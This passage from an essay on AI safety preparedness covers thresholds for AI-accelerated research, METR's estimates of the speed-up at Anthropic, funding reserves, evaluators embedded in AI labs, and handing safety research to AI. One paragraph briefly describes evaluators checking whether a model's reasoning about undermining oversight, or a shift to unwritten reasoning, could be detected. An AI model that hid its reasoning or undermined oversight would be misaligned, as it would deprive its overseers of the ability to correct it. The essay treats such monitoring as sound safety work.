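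People can still disagree about whether a numerical trigger has been reached. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had made its research less than twice as fast. A private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which tests AI systems, had access to the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A trigger works better if someone other than the company decides when it has been reached, and if it takes effect as soon as the range of plausible estimates includes the threshold.

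A reserve is for shifts that nobody notices in time. A funder could keep some money and computing time uncommitted, and researchers on current projects could agree in advance to switch if a shift happens. This is much cheaper than paying people to wait. The reserve has to be usable quickly, because a team that needs a year to hire staff and get access to chips would be too late if Alexander is right, and probably also if Byrnes is. Some of the money already exists. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, though this was for its own evaluations and not for a reserve.

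### Evaluators inside the laboratories

OpenAI's researchers had convincing evidence for reasoning models ten or eleven months before the public did. An outsider with access to the company's internal research could have had most of that time to prepare. In 2026 companies began to allow something like this access. Before then, outside testers usually saw only a finished model shortly before its release.

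Independent evaluators' access has grown in stages. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report described in its *Progress Report* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. Dario Amodei's original pledge covered training processes as well as finished models, which matters because a new method would show up in training first.

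Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the first result, which came out on November 5. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that a combined benchmark score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

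METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a small team can learn a lot quickly, but that the public may hear little of it. It reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that, to avoid helping rival developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. This is a serious problem for early warning, because a new method is what a company most wants to hide. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require the removal of information about its model architectures.

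Under such rules, evaluators could still warn that a coming change will make written reasoning less informative, without describing the change itself. They could also run existing safety tools on the new design inside the company and publish how well the tools worked. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which gives companies some reason not to abuse the rule.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review limited to OpenAI's own alignment tests after pretraining. Its reviewers might never see an experiment with a new architecture. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will follow models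 through training, testing and internal use. One of their questions is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining oversight, so they would have a good chance of noticing a move to reasoning without words.

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the promise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR's arrangement with Anthropic because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator. They matter less for early warning,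 which requires only that evaluators notice something and are allowed to report it. However, a company could still end the arrangement just when there was something to report.

Access to a few companies also doesn't help evaluators study a method developed elsewhere. Three people at a university built AlexNet with two gaming graphics cards. If Byrnes is right about how little computing power the next method will need, tens of thousands of groups could build it once the idea is known, and evaluators at the largest laboratories might be among the last to hear about it.

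### When AI does the research

METR's figures suggest that the time for preparation is already shrinking, because progress is now twice as fast as before and two years bring as much as four used to. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration, but its estimates are very uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data put the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

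Faster research does not necessarily raise $p$, because $p$ depends on whether the next method arrives before dangerous systems do, not on how soon either arrives. If AI speeds up work on current methods and the search for new ones equally, both arrive sooner and $p$ stays the same. The TasteVal experiments suggest that AI is so far better at exploring known directions than at finding new ones. If this continues, work on current methods will speed up more than the search for new ones, and $p$ will fall. If AI becomes good at inventing methods, $p$ could rise sharply, and several new methods might arrive too close together for people to adapt to each one.

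Safety researchers can use the same AI tools, but not every part of their work will speed up. Suppose AI does half the work on a project four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project takes $0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$ times as long, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Negotiating access and deciding what to test may stay slow. Retesting known safety tools on a new design is much easier to automate, because the task is well defined and people can check the results. It is therefore particularly worth automating now, and doing so gives people more time to work out which problems those safety tools miss.

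Wentworth and Greenblatt disagree about when people can hand safety research over to AI. Wentworth fears that people will accept AI-written research that looks good but fails after the next change of method, and he concludes that they must first understand for themselves what would carry over. Greenblatt thinks people could test an AI's judgement in other ways and then trust it to handle later changes. He guesses that careful work with current methods could reduce the risk of such a handover to perhaps 25%.

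The two views differ less about what to do first. Before handing safety research over to AI systems, people could give one the safety literature of 2016 and ask which results would still hold for language models. The answers are now known, so they could check its judgement, provided that its training data contained nothing written after 2016.
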